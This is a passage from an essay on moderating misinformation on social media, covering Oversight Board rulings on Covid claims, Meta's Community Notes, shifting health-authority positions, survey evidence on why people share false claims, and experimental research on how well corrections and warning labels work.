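The Oversight Board requires more evidence of harm than POFMA does. In October 2020, a user posted in a French Facebook group about Covid that had more than 500,000 members. The user criticised France's medicines regulator for refusing to authorise hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin, and called the combination a cure and a "harmless drug". About 50,000 people saw the post. Facebook removed it because health authorities had found no cure, and because people who believe in a cure may ignore precautions or medicate themselves.

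In the Oversight Board's *Claimed COVID cure* decision of January 2021, the Board ordered Facebook to restore the post. It held that Facebook had treated every false claim about a cure as an imminent danger without examining this one. The Board listed factors that bear on imminence:

- the speaker's status and credibility
- how many people the post reaches
- its precise wording
- whether vulnerable readers can easily get the supposed treatment

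The user's sincerity isn't on the list. The strongest point in the user's favor was that the post urged a government agency to change its policy and did not tell readers to take anything. The drugs also required a prescription in France. A post telling people to drink bleach would have had a much weaker case, since most people can buy bleach.

The Board then applied a three-part test from human rights law. Facebook had a legitimate aim, public health, but it failed the other two parts. Its rule was too vague because it didn't define "misinformation" and the relevant policies were scattered across several web pages. Facebook also hadn't shown that removal was the least intrusive way to protect people, since it could have labeled the post, demoted it or limited sharing.

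Meta restored the post but did not accept the reasoning. The company argued in its *Case on Hydroxychloroquine, Azithromycin and COVID‑19* that people who think a cure exists are less likely to wear masks or keep their distance, and that one infected person's behaviour can lead to thousands of infections within days. It added that people outside France read French, and that medicines cross borders.

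Meta has the stronger argument about geography. The Board itself noted that the group might have French-speaking members elsewhere, but criticized Facebook for not examining the risk to them. On the main point, the Board seems right. Meta's theory of harm would apply to almost any optimistic claim about Covid treatment, so a moderator can't use it to decide which of those claims to remove. Later in 2021, the Board upheld Facebook's decision to leave up a post about lockdowns in Brazil and repeated its advice to use milder measures when harm is possible but not imminent.

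In its 2023 opinion, the Board reviewed Meta's whole system for removing false claims about Covid. Meta had a list of about 80 such claims, including that nobody had died of Covid and that vaccines make people magnetic. Between March 2020 and July 2022, it removed 27 million pieces of content under this policy and restored 1.3 million of them, almost 5%, after appeals. The true share of wrongful removals was probably higher, since not everyone appeals and Meta did not review every appeal.

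The Oversight Board nevertheless told Meta to keep removing these claims for as long as the World Health Organization (WHO) classified Covid as a global emergency. This is slightly at odds with the 2021 decision, in which the Board objected to Meta removing a post on the basis of a general theory about posts of that kind. The Board reached its later position partly because of the emergency and partly because Meta refused to vary the policy by country, arguing that this would confuse users and cause more mistakes. The Board complained that this refusal had frustrated its attempts to reconcile competing views. A language model could fairly easily follow a different policy prompt for each country, which weakens Meta's objection, though posts would still cross borders.

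The Board also asked Meta to re-examine each of the 80 claims with a wider range of experts. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* records that the company declined after the WHO ended the emergency in May 2023, because the recommendation had assumed a continuing emergency. Engadget's *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many countries* reported that Meta kept enforcing the policy only in countries that still considered Covid an emergency, which excluded the United States. So Meta never published an account of which removals had been justified. Such an account would have been very useful for training an AI moderator on these decisions.

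### The Oversight Board on Community Notes

Once Meta had ended fact-checking in the United States and planned to take Community Notes abroad, the question for the Board became whether notes could handle the errors that Meta leaves up. Meta didn't ask this directly in its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025). It asked which countries to leave out and requested that the Board not consider the product's design and algorithm.

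The Oversight Board gave a broader answer in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026. It liked that notes add speech without demoting the post or penalising its author. Many harms of misinformation, such as political polarization and loss of trust, are too indirect to justify a legal ban, and the Board considers measures short of removal more proportionate for them. The crime post is a good example.

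But the Board had "serious doubts" that notes could meaningfully address misinformation linked to harm, because notes arrive late, few are published, and they depend on reliable sources existing elsewhere. Some of its evidence came from the 2024 riots that followed a knife attack in Southport, England. Five prominent accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts at the height of the riots, and only one of those posts received a note.

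Notes can also cause harm. Two groups that are hostile to each other may both dislike a third, and the bridging algorithm would reward their agreement. If a neighbour wrongly blames a refugee family for a measles outbreak, raters from both groups might rate as helpful a note that repeats the accusation. The Board told Meta to give this risk of harm more weight than the risk that a note fails to help. It advised against introducing notes in countries in crisis or protracted conflict, and recommended leaving out repressive countries until Meta could show that it protects contributors' identities. It also found that authors cannot appeal a note they think is wrong, although Meta is considering letting them request more ratings.

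This opinion offers only limited evidence about how well Meta's notes work. Meta gave the Board only some high-level figures in confidence, so the Board relied mostly on studies of X. It did not evaluate how well notes had worked in the United States, and it took no position on whether Meta should expand them. Unlike the Board's decision about the French post, the opinion doesn't bind Meta, as Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board’s Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout* points out.

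Meta replied in its *Community Notes PAO* that it would implement the main recommendation "in part". It promised to consider the Board's criteria and keep the Board informed. It also stressed that notes don't replace its removal rules, which remain unchanged. That answers part of the Board's worry, because Meta can still remove a post giving the wrong voting time without waiting for a note. It doesn't help with false claims that could cause harm more slowly or less directly.

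On 9 September 2026, Meta announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Mexico, Colombia and Venezuela. Users won't see the notes during the tests, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America*. But Meta hopes notes will become its standard way of adding context, and Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) described the tests as a step toward replacing professional fact-checkers in the region.

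The next day, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) responded that some of these countries certainly had the risk factors the Board had warned about. They welcomed the decision to test first, but asked Meta to base any launch on an analysis of each country's risks. The Board had not yet received the first report on its criteria. The co-chairs also asked Meta to first review how notes had performed in the United States and release the data, and not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because note writers often cite fact-checkers.

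Meta's main evidence for notes was that their daily volume in the American pilot had reached double that of independent fact-checks. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* tested whether notes appeared on the posts that fact-checkers had checked. Of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, 3.0% had a corrective note, compared with 20.5% for X's programme. The sample includes only posts that AFP chose to check, so notes may be correcting many other errors. But the figure suggests that notes on Instagram are a poor substitute for fact-checking on the claims that fact-checkers consider important.

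### Who certifies that a claim is false

All of these removal rules need somebody to decide what is false. In Singapore a minister decides, subject to appeal, and in a British prosecution a court does. Meta relies on outside experts, who for health claims are mostly public health authorities.

In one example from the 2023 opinion, Meta noticed posts claiming that Covid vaccines cause heart attacks, and asked a health authority whether the claim was false and could lead people to refuse vaccines. The authority answered that there was "no evidence" for it and that unfounded fear could lead to refusals. It also mentioned reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, especially in young men. An expert can easily see that these points are consistent, but a moderator working from a list of banned claims might delete a true post about myocarditis because it resembles the false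 one about heart attacks.

The list of claims to remove is sometimes wrong, or at least premature. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the WHO and other health organizations, Facebook began removing the claim that Covid was "man-made or manufactured". It stopped on 26 May, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin. Both announcements appear in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed* (Rosen, 2020), a web page by the company's head of integrity.

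Facebook had spent 107 days deleting one side of an unresolved question, though its reversal didn't mean that the claim was true. The link to imminent harm was also unclear, because someone can believe that a laboratory made the virus and still wear a mask and get vaccinated. An honest person who posted the theory that March might have lost the post and received a strike for an opinion that Facebook allowed by June. A fact-check label would have been just as mistaken, but readers could still have seen the post.

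Meta later accepted the Board's recommendation to define a claim as "false" if it was false on the best available evidence when Meta last re-evaluated the policy. This is more honest than treating the list as permanent, but it leaves open how often Meta should re-evaluate and what should happen when an authority changes its position without new evidence.

For years, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said on its website that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November 2025 it changed the page. HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025) reports that the new version said "vaccines do not cause autism" was "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had not ruled out the possibility that they do. Asuka Koda of CNN reported that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, directed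 the change, and that dozens of studies have found no link.

The CDC revised the page again in July 2026 but kept the statement that the claim is not evidence-based (Funk, 2026, *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*). In August, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that Kennedy's own research had yet to produce any evidence of a link. The WHO still finds no evidence of one.

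Meta's standard still lists "vaccines cause autism" as a claim to remove. But the rule above the list applies when "public health authorities" conclude that a claim is false, and it doesn't cover cases where those authorities disagree. Meta said it relied on both the WHO and the CDC for Covid claims.

The effect on an AI moderator would depend on the policy prompt. If the prompt contains Meta's list, the model keeps removing the claim regardless of the CDC's page. If the prompt tells the model to look up what health authorities currently conclude, it may find the CDC's page and leave the claim up in the United States while removing it elsewhere. When the CDC first rewrote the page, the model could have found both answers there, because the CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk and explained in a footnote that it had done so because of an agreement with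 a senator.

The two reversals call for different responses. Facebook was right to stop removing the claim in 2021, because investigators were still examining the origin of the virus. In 2025, an agency changed its wording but the research stayed the same, so the probability that the claim is false hardly changed. A platform should therefore re-examine the evidence when an authority changes its position, and change its rule only if the evidence has changed.

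The CDC's new wording strengthens the case for rebuttal when a parent quotes the page. The parent is accurately reporting what a government agency has published, and may have had good reason to trust it. Removing the post would hide the agency's position from people who want to dispute it, whereas a note could explain what the studies found. The usual arguments for removal still apply to a flat statement that vaccines cause autism, which goes further than the CDC does.

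## What surveys show about who posts errors and what the public wants removed

A parent who quotes the CDC's page probably believes it. With most false posts, a moderator has less evidence of what the poster believes, so it would help to know how often people believe the false claims they share. Estimates vary widely, mostly because many people don't seem to decide whether a claim is true before sharing it.

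### How much false sharing is sincere

The most useful estimate comes from Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*. They recruited 710 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and showed them true and false news headlines. One group only said whether they would share each headline. The other group had to judge whether a headline was accurate immediately before deciding whether to share it. By comparing the groups, the researchers split the sharing of false headlines into three parts:

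- **Confusion, 33.1%.** People judged the headline accurate and shared it.
- **Preference, 15.8%.** People judged it inaccurate and shared it anyway.
- **Inattention, 51.2%.** This is the sharing that disappeared once people had to think about accuracy.

These are rough figures. The 95% confidence interval for inattention runs from 38% to 62%, and its lead over confusion was not statistically significant.

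How much of this sharing was sincere depends on what the inattentive half believed. If people assume a headline is true unless something makes them doubt it, the inattentive sharers believed what they shared, and about 84% of the sharing was in good faith. If they had no belief either way, only the confused third made sincere errors in the strict sense. Pennycook and colleagues leave the question open.

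The choice between the strict and generous counts matters for the cost rule. In the early-note example, the moderator should leave the post up only if the author is more than about 66% likely to be sincere, so a moderator with no other evidence would remove it using the strict count and leave it up using the generous one. The generous count seems better here, because someone who stops sharing a claim when asked whether it is accurate might well respond to a rebuttal too.

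Sharing a headline is poor evidence of believing it. In an earlier experiment with about 1,000 people, also by Pennycook and colleagues, participants would consider sharing 37.4% of the false headlines that suited their politics, but rated only 18.2% of such headlines as accurate. For example, 51% of Republicans would have considered sharing a false headline about police arresting over 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests, but only about 16% thought it was accurate.

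The sharing in these surveys was hypothetical, and the false headlines were blatant fake news about American politics. A wrong closing time or a misread crime chart is much easier to believe, so people who post such errors are probably more often sincere. The experiment may also have miscounted some liars as inattentive, because someone willing to share a false headline might hold back after just marking it as false in front of a researcher.

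The researchers also tried a version on Twitter, with 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars. They sent each user a private message asking how accurate they thought one non-political headline was. Over the next 24 hours, the users shared news from somewhat better sources. The improvement appeared in plain retweets but not in posts where users added their own words. This suggests that inattention explains less about people who write their own posts, like the man with the crime chart.

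Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) instead attribute careless sharing to habit. Platforms reward people for sharing whatever gets a reaction, and eventually they share automatically, even when the news is false or conflicts with their own politics. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers consider the relationship between misinformation outrage and the sharing of content* describes eight studies in which misinformation provoked more outrage than trustworthy news did, and outrage predicted sharing. The article concludes that people often share what they know to be false to signal loyalty to a party or a moral position. That may be right, but angry people might also share news without checking whether it is true.

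### What people admit to

A simpler method is to ask people whether they share things they think are false. Littrell, Klofstad and colleagues (2023), in *Who knowingly shares false political information online?*, surveyed 2,001 Americans in May and June 2022. Of these, 14% agreed with a statement about sharing political information on social media "even though I believe it may be false".

The words "may be" make this figure hard to interpret. Someone fairly confident in a story but with some doubt could honestly agree with the statement. Littrell and colleagues accept that agreement might reflect only a carefree attitude to the truth, though they also describe strong agreement as an admission of lying. People who agreed were more likely to say they had been mean to others online "just for kicks", so at least some of them probably weren't just admitting doubt.

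*From Dark to Light* (Metzger, Flanagin and colleagues, 2021) collects several earlier surveys that produced similar numbers. In one, 8.9% of participants admitted sharing news they thought was made up, and 17.1% had shared news they thought was exaggerated. In another, 17.3% of British people who shared news on social media had knowingly shared something made up. The Pew Research Center found that 14% of American adults had shared a story they knew was fake.

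These surveys probably understate lying, because few people like to admit to it and someone willing to deceive their followers may also deceive a pollster. But some respondents might confess as a joke, which would inflate the figure.

But self-report also understates sincere errors, perhaps by more, because people can report only the mistakes they have discovered. The parent who still thinks measles cannot kill would honestly tell Pew that they had never shared anything false. *Why do people share political information and misinformation online* (Perach et al., 2023) cites Pew's finding that 23% of Americans had shared a false political story, knowingly or not. Next to Pew's 14%, this seems to mean that most people who had shared a false story had done so knowingly at least once, but the 23% leaves out people who never discovered their mistake.

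Careful people make these mistakes too. *No one is immune to misinformation* surveyed subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter, who were very concerned about misinformation and thought they were very good at spotting it. Even so, 31% said they had shared something they later found to be false. When asked why they shared claims they weren't sure about, 38% said they wanted a second opinion. If a platform removes such a post, it also removes the replies the person wanted.

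People who share a story they know is false may not mean to deceive anyone. Metzger and colleagues point out that some share it to mock it or to warn others. Their example is a 2016 hoax that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump. One user might post it with "See, this proves I was right all along" and another with "Oh yeah right, sure he did". A survey that asks only whether people knowingly shared a fake story would count the second user together with a party operative who shared it to deceive people.

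*Moral Deliberation Reduces People's Intentions to Share Headlines* reports that social media users in the United Kingdom said they would share false political claims 17.5% of the time after identifying them as false. This figure looks similar to the others but measures something different, because it is a percentage of the falsehoods people recognised, whereas Pennycook's 15.8% is a percentage of all the false headlines people would have shared.

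None of these percentages measures how many of the false claims readers see are lies. Suppose 100 people post false claims and 14 of them are lying. If each honest poster gets 100 views and each liar gets 1,000, the liars get 14,000 of the 22,600 views, or about 62%. Real audiences can be even more uneven. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in 2021 that 12 accounts were behind 65% of the anti-vaccine misinformation on Facebook and Twitter. Facebook disputed the estimate, and the account owners may have believed everything they posted. Still, a survey of ordinary users is a poor guide to whether the few people with the largest audiences are sincere, and their posts can do the most harm.

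### What Americans would remove

*Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of what the public wants done. It is a conjoint experiment, which measures how much each feature of a case affects people's decisions. The researchers fill in a case template with random features and ask people to decide what should be done. Because the features vary independently, any difference between the decisions in all the first-offence cases and those in all the repeat-offence cases comes from the offence history, apart from chance.

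In late 2021, 2,564 Americans judged 16 cases each, giving 40,845 judgments in total. Each case described the person who posted, their party and number of followers, the topic, whether the posts were misleading or completely false, whether this was a first offence, and what happened as a result of the posts. Respondents chose whether to remove the posts or do nothing, and then whether to suspend the account indefinitely, suspend it temporarily, issue a warning or do nothing.

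| Topic | Would remove the posts | Would suspend the account |
|---|---|---|
| Holocaust denial | 71% | 51% |
| Election denial | 69% | 49% |
| Opposition to vaccines | 66% | 44% |
| Climate change denial | 58% | 35% |

In the Max Planck Society's *Free speech vs. harmful misinformation*, respondents removed the posts in 66% of cases across all topics. They suspended the account in 45% of cases and issued a warning in another 33%.

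Three features had the largest effects, measured here in percentage points:

| Change in the case | Effect on removal | Effect on suspension |
|---|---|---|
| From climate change denial to Holocaust denial | +13 | +16 |
| From no harm to severe harm | +9 | +19 |
| From first offence to repeated offence | +4 | +17 |

Nine points is a modest effect for severe harm, which in the election cases meant a violent demonstration in which five people died. A peaceful demonstration had no more effect than no consequences.

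The poster's identity, party and audience mattered little, and so did whether a post was misleading or completely false. Respondents might therefore have been about as willing to delete the crime post as to delete an invented statistic.

Kozyreva and colleagues did not include sincerity among the features, but they treated repeated offences as a rough sign of bad intent. A repeated offence raised suspensions by 17 points and removals by only 4, which fits the view that blame should affect the penalty more than the removal. But repetition is a bad proxy for lying. A parent who sincerely believes that measles cannot kill may say so every week, while the operative needs to post the wrong closing time only once. The researchers acknowledge that respondents may also have punished repetition because it spreads the claim further.

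More direct evidence about intent is scarce. Kozyreva and colleagues cite a 2019 Twitter survey in which more than 90% of people supported removing misleading, altered content that was clearly intended to cause certain kinds of harm. Because this combines intent with harm, it doesn't show how many respondents would have left up an honest person's post. *Moral judgment of objectionable online content* examines how a poster's intention affects reporting and punishment, but it concerns morally charged images, and people may judge someone who approves of a cruel picture quite differently from someone who misread a leaflet.

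### The partisan gap

A small minority of Democrats in the conjoint experiment wanted to leave the posts up. Republicans were almost evenly split on three of the topics, and most would have left climate change denial up. Holocaust denial was the only topic on which a majority of every party group chose removal.

Republicans may have removed less partly because they believed more of the claims. Only 32% of Republicans rejected the statement that the 2020 election was stolen from Trump, compared with 84% of Democrats. Republicans with accurate beliefs were more willing to act than other Republicans, but they still removed less than Democrats with accurate beliefs did.

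The Debrief describes a separate survey of 673 Democrats and 447 Republicans, conducted in summer 2021. Even Republicans who agreed that a headline was false were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed, and more than twice as likely to call removal censorship. Better fact-checking would therefore not settle the disagreement, because much of it is about what to do with claims that both sides know are false.

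Favouritism seems to explain less. In the conjoint experiment, neither Republicans nor Democrats were harsher on accounts from the other party. However, the summer survey found some evidence that Democrats preferred to leave up falsehoods that helped their own side.

### Other countries

Americans may be unusually reluctant to remove posts. The Technical University of Munich (2025) and the University of Oxford surveyed around 13,500 people in ten countries in October and November 2024. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation social media platforms global survey shows* reports that a majority in every country leaned towards platforms free of hate speech or misinformation over platforms with unlimited free speech. According to *People Are In Favor Of Social Media Moderation*, 79% overall wanted platforms to remove incitement to violence, but only 63% of Americans did. Just 14%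 would leave threats up for other users to answer.

*Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026) offered people more choices. It showed 13,475 people a post calling members of a group "filthy animals" and asked whether the platform should leave it alone, label it, reduce its reach, remove it or suspend the account. Support for intervening was widespread, though weaker in the United States than in countries such as France, Brazil and South Africa. In most countries, people on the right were less likely to choose removal or suspension. These results probably don't independently confirm the 2025 results, since both studies cover the same countries and their samples are almost identical in size.

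Applying these survey answers to sincere errors is also risky. A note can correct a wrong closing time but not a post that calls people animals. People who see little point in replying to a threat or a slur might still want somebody to reply to the parent.

### What a majority can settle

The conjoint experiment didn't include rebuttal as an option, so it can't show that people prefer removal to rebuttal. Some of the 66% might have chosen a label or a community note over deletion. Kozyreva and colleagues recommend trying less intrusive measures first.

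The cases also specified what harm the posts had caused, but a moderator has to decide before knowing whether anyone will skip a vaccination, and often can't find out afterwards. All four topics were well-known falsehoods that platforms already had policies on, unlike most mistakes people make in neighbourhood groups.

Surveys are more useful for setting the values in the cost rule, because how bad it is to delete a true post, compared with leaving up a dangerous false one, depends partly on what people care about. Surveys can also disprove an executive's claim that users want no moderation at all. Kozyreva and colleagues argue that ignoring the public's answers would risk people's trust in the rules.

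However, a majority can't make a claim false, as the answers about the stolen election show. It also can't take away the minority's reasons for wanting to speak. Mill thought that humanity would be no more justified in silencing one person than that person would be in silencing humanity. Democrats and independents in the conjoint experiment tended to remove posts even when they had no harmful consequences. A platform that followed their preferences would delete harmless errors, and those removals would be hard to defend as necessary under the Oversight Board's human rights test.

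People's preferences also depend partly on factual beliefs that might be wrong. *Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness* (2025) links support for a measure to how well people think it works. Someone who favours deleting the measles post because they assume nobody reads corrections might change their mind if they saw evidence that corrections work.

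## What experiments show about correcting false beliefs

In most experiments, a correction lowers belief in a false claim but usually doesn't eliminate it. Someone who would delete the measles post because they think corrections don't work is therefore probably wrong, at least about the people who read them. But researchers generally show the correction to everyone who saw the claim, which a platform can't do.

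### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly divide people into three groups. One sees nothing, another reads a false claim, and the third reads the claim followed by a correction. Everyone then rates the claim's accuracy, and some researchers ask again days or weeks later. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* describes an experiment like this from summer 2021, in which each participant went through three rounds and could be assigned to a different group each time.

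Suppose average belief in a claim is 20 out of 100 among people who saw nothing, 60 among those who read only the claim, and 40 among those who also read a correction. The correction effect is the 20-point drop from 60 to 40. The persistence effect is the 20 points by which corrected readers still believe the claim more than people who never saw it. The correction therefore removed half of the belief that the claim added. If harm rises in proportion to belief, then r in the cost rule, the share of later harm that a rebuttal prevents, is one half.

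Participants who saw neither the false claim nor a correction are much like readers who never see a post because a moderator removed it early. These experiments therefore allow a rough comparison of removal with rebuttal, though most were not designed to test moderation.

### How much a correction does

A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one average. The result is often a number called d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers typically vary. The same result can be expressed more intuitively as the chance that a randomly chosen person who saw a correction believes the claim less than a randomly chosen person who didn't. If corrections did nothing, that chance would be 50%.

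Four meta-analyses report quite different average effects for corrections. *Debunking* (Chan et al., 2017) and *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) covered many kinds of misinformation. *Fact-Checking* (Walter et al., 2020) covered only politics, and *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracin, 2025) gave a figure for science. The percentages below assume that people's ratings follow a bell curve, and the d for *How to unring the bell* was converted from a correlation of 0.35.

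| Meta-analysis | d | Chance that the corrected person believes the claim less |
|---|---|---|
| *Debunking* | 1.14 to 1.33 | 79% to 83% |
| Walter and Murphy | about 0.75 | 70% |
| Chan and Albarracin | 0.39 | 61% |
| Walter and colleagues | 0.29 | 58% |

Much of the variation may come from differences between the claims. Walter and Murphy found a correlation of 0.48 for misinformation that researchers invented and only 0.14 for real-world misinformation. People can easily change their minds about a fictional event. The polling post may be closer to the invented kind, since hardly anyone is attached to a closing time, while the measles and crime posts concern subjects people already have views about.

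The science figure comes from a dispute. In 2023 Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation were "on average, not successful". After they fixed some coding errors, their average was 0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But they had averaged correction effects with persistence effects, counting persistence as negative. With the invented numbers above, that means averaging +20 and −20 and getting zero. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who hoped to lose ten pounds and lost five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would also give zero, but it would be wrong to conclude that the diet had failed. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same objection.

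Chan and Albarracin reply that they were asking whether corrections eliminate a misconception, and never said corrections have no effect. They add that studies with ineffective corrections seem to be missing from the published literature, so even the 0.39 estimate may be too high. That is a fair warning, but their critics are right that the original headline was misleading. A moderator needs to know how much a correction reduces a false belief and how much of the belief remains, which can't be read from a single average.

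Simmons estimated the two effects separately, at 0.48 for correction and 0.39 for persistence. On those figures, a correction undoes about 55% of the damage, close to the 50% in the worked example for the cost rule. The 55% is little better than a guess, because only 28% of the experiments measured both effects and Simmons thinks the studies differ too much for either average to mean anything.

When people already believe a false claim, a correction can lower their belief by more than reading the claim raised it. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, ran simultaneous experiments on 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Reading the misinformation raised belief in it by less than 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and reading the fact-check lowered belief by at least 0.59 points. People who read both therefore ended up believing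 the claim less than people who had read neither, presumably because many people already found it plausible.

If half the neighbourhood already suspects that measles is harmless, deleting the measles post will hardly change what anyone thinks, but a good rebuttal might. The wrong closing time is new to everyone, so readers who never see it won't be misled.

Porter and Wood tested professional fact-checks, and a neighbour's reply may do much less. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, showed real Facebook posts about Covid to 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, some with a short comment debunking them. The comments lowered belief by 0.01 to 0.16 points on a four-point scale, and the effect was statistically significant only in India when the comment linked to a fact-check. British participants barely believed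 the false posts anyway, which left little to correct. The comments were also very short, and the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, finds that debunking works best when it gives a detailed reason why the claim is wrong. A nurse who explains what measles does to the lungs should therefore do better than a stranger who writes "fake".

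### What survives a correction

People who read a retraction often go on reasoning as if the original claim were true. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the usual test. People read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and later read that the liquids did not cause it. When asked what could have caused the explosions, many still mention flammable chemicals, although they remember the other details of the story well.

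One explanation for why people keep relying on a retracted claim is that they remember both statements but fail to retrieve the retraction when they need it. Another is that they never properly rebuild their mental picture of what happened. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) found evidence for the second explanation. Its 435 participants read about a waterworks that shut down after fish died, with an accusation against a company and then a retraction, each from either a credible journalist or a dubious blogger. Credibility made a difference only if readers learned who was speaking before they read the statement. Learning it afterwards had no effect, even though this was well before the final questions. A correction note may therefore work better if it names its source at the start instead of in a link at the end.

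Removing a false cause leaves the event unexplained. In *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, people who read a correction that referred only vaguely to the claim and offered no alternative mentioned the misinformation as often as people who had read no correction. The notice "This post contains false voting information" is similarly vague and offers no alternative.

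Lepoutre's advice was to state the truth without repeating the falsehood. Memory research partly contradicts this. According to *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, corrections that showed both the false headline and the true one produced the most lasting change, largely because people later recognised that the claim had been corrected. But in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) compared formats across four experiments and found little difference between them. A correction that repeats the error, such as "Polls close at 8 p.m., not 7 p.m.", is probably fine.

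It is unclear how much misinformation still influences people after it is corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* and found a very small remaining influence, equivalent to a d of about 0.1, compared with the 0.39 that Simmons found for science. They also found that a correction works better when it comes from the source of the misinformation, which strengthens the case for first asking the volunteer to correct the post. A correction from the volunteer, such as "Sorry, I misread the leaflet, it's eight", may persuade more followers than a label would.

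Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections are less effective when time has passed since the claim or when people have heard the claim repeatedly. The cost rule uses the same r for early and late notes, so it probably overestimates how much late notes help.

The effect of a correction also fades. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 people in which fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but most of the change had gone within two weeks. Reminders made it last longer. Porter and Wood could still detect most of their effects after more than two weeks. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because an effect that has shrunk by two-thirds can still be detectable in a large sample. Fading matters more for a correction about measles, which has to last until the child's vaccination and that could be months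 away, than for a correction to the polling post, which only has to last until eight that evening.

### The backfire effect

In an experiment reported in Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010), participants read a mock news article suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Some also read a correction, and the conservatives who did became more convinced that the weapons had existed. Largely because of this paper, many people who wrote about misinformation believed for several years that corrections could make matters worse. If this happened generally, answering committed believers would be worse than ignoring them.

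Corrections don't generally seem to backfire by strengthening the false belief. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people, choosing polarised topics where a backfire seemed most likely, and found none. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* notes that many other reported backfires have also failed to replicate.

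A related worry is that a correction introduces the claim to people who had never heard it. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tested this by showing some people a correction without the original claim. Those people did not rely on the claim more than people who had seen neither, whether the researchers asked immediately or a week later. People who had reason to distrust the correction showed a hint of a backfire in their written answers, but not in their ratings. McGowan's objection that a bell can't be unrung is therefore weaker than it looked, at least for belief. These experiments don't test her other point, that a denial keeps everyone talking about whether some group is lazy.

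### Warning labels

Short warning labels also reduce people's belief in false headlines and their willingness to share them. Martel and Rand's *Fact-Checker Warning Labels Are Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-Checkers* (2024) tested labels on more than 14,000 Americans and found that belief fell by about 28% and willingness to share by about 25%. Among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were about 13% and 17%.

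Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024) reports a higher figure from Meta, that 59% of Facebook and Instagram users in Spain decided not to share something after a warning that it was false. Maldita.es is a fact-checker with an interest in the result, and the figure doesn't show how many people would have backed out at any pop-up asking whether they were sure.

The main drawback of labels is the implied truth effect. If some false posts have a label, readers may assume that the others have passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues measured this in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). With no labels, people would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. When some of the false headlines had a label, people would consider sharing 16.1% of the labeled ones and 36.2% of the unlabeled ones.

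On those figures, labels reduce the total sharing of false headlines only if they cover more than about 32% of them. This assumes the effect stays the same however many labels people see, but someone who sees one label a month probably doesn't conclude that everything else is true. The effect also disappeared when the researchers marked true headlines as true, which would be a lot of work for human fact-checkers and less for an AI.

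Altay and colleagues found no such spillover from user comments. Perhaps users don't take a neighbour's comment under one post as a sign that anybody has checked the others. They might take a platform's label that way, especially if they knew that an AI moderator read every post.

Labels and fact-checks can also make people doubt true statements. In Hoes and colleagues' *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), one style of fact-check lowered Americans' belief in false statements by 0.35 points and raised their scepticism about true ones by 0.11. The smaller effect could still matter more, because people read far more true statements than false ones. People may also be too sceptical already, since *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 67 articles in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news.

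### AI as the corrector

Conspiracy beliefs are hard to correct. The meta-analysis *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* covers 56 samples with 27,996 people and finds an average effect of only 0.16. In *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best* (Dolan, 2026), Lukasz Stasielowicz, who wrote the meta-analysis, says that checking the specific dates, quotations and numbers in a theory works better than ridicule or lessons in general scepticism. A language model can respond to whatever details a believer raises, whereas a leaflet cannot cover them all.

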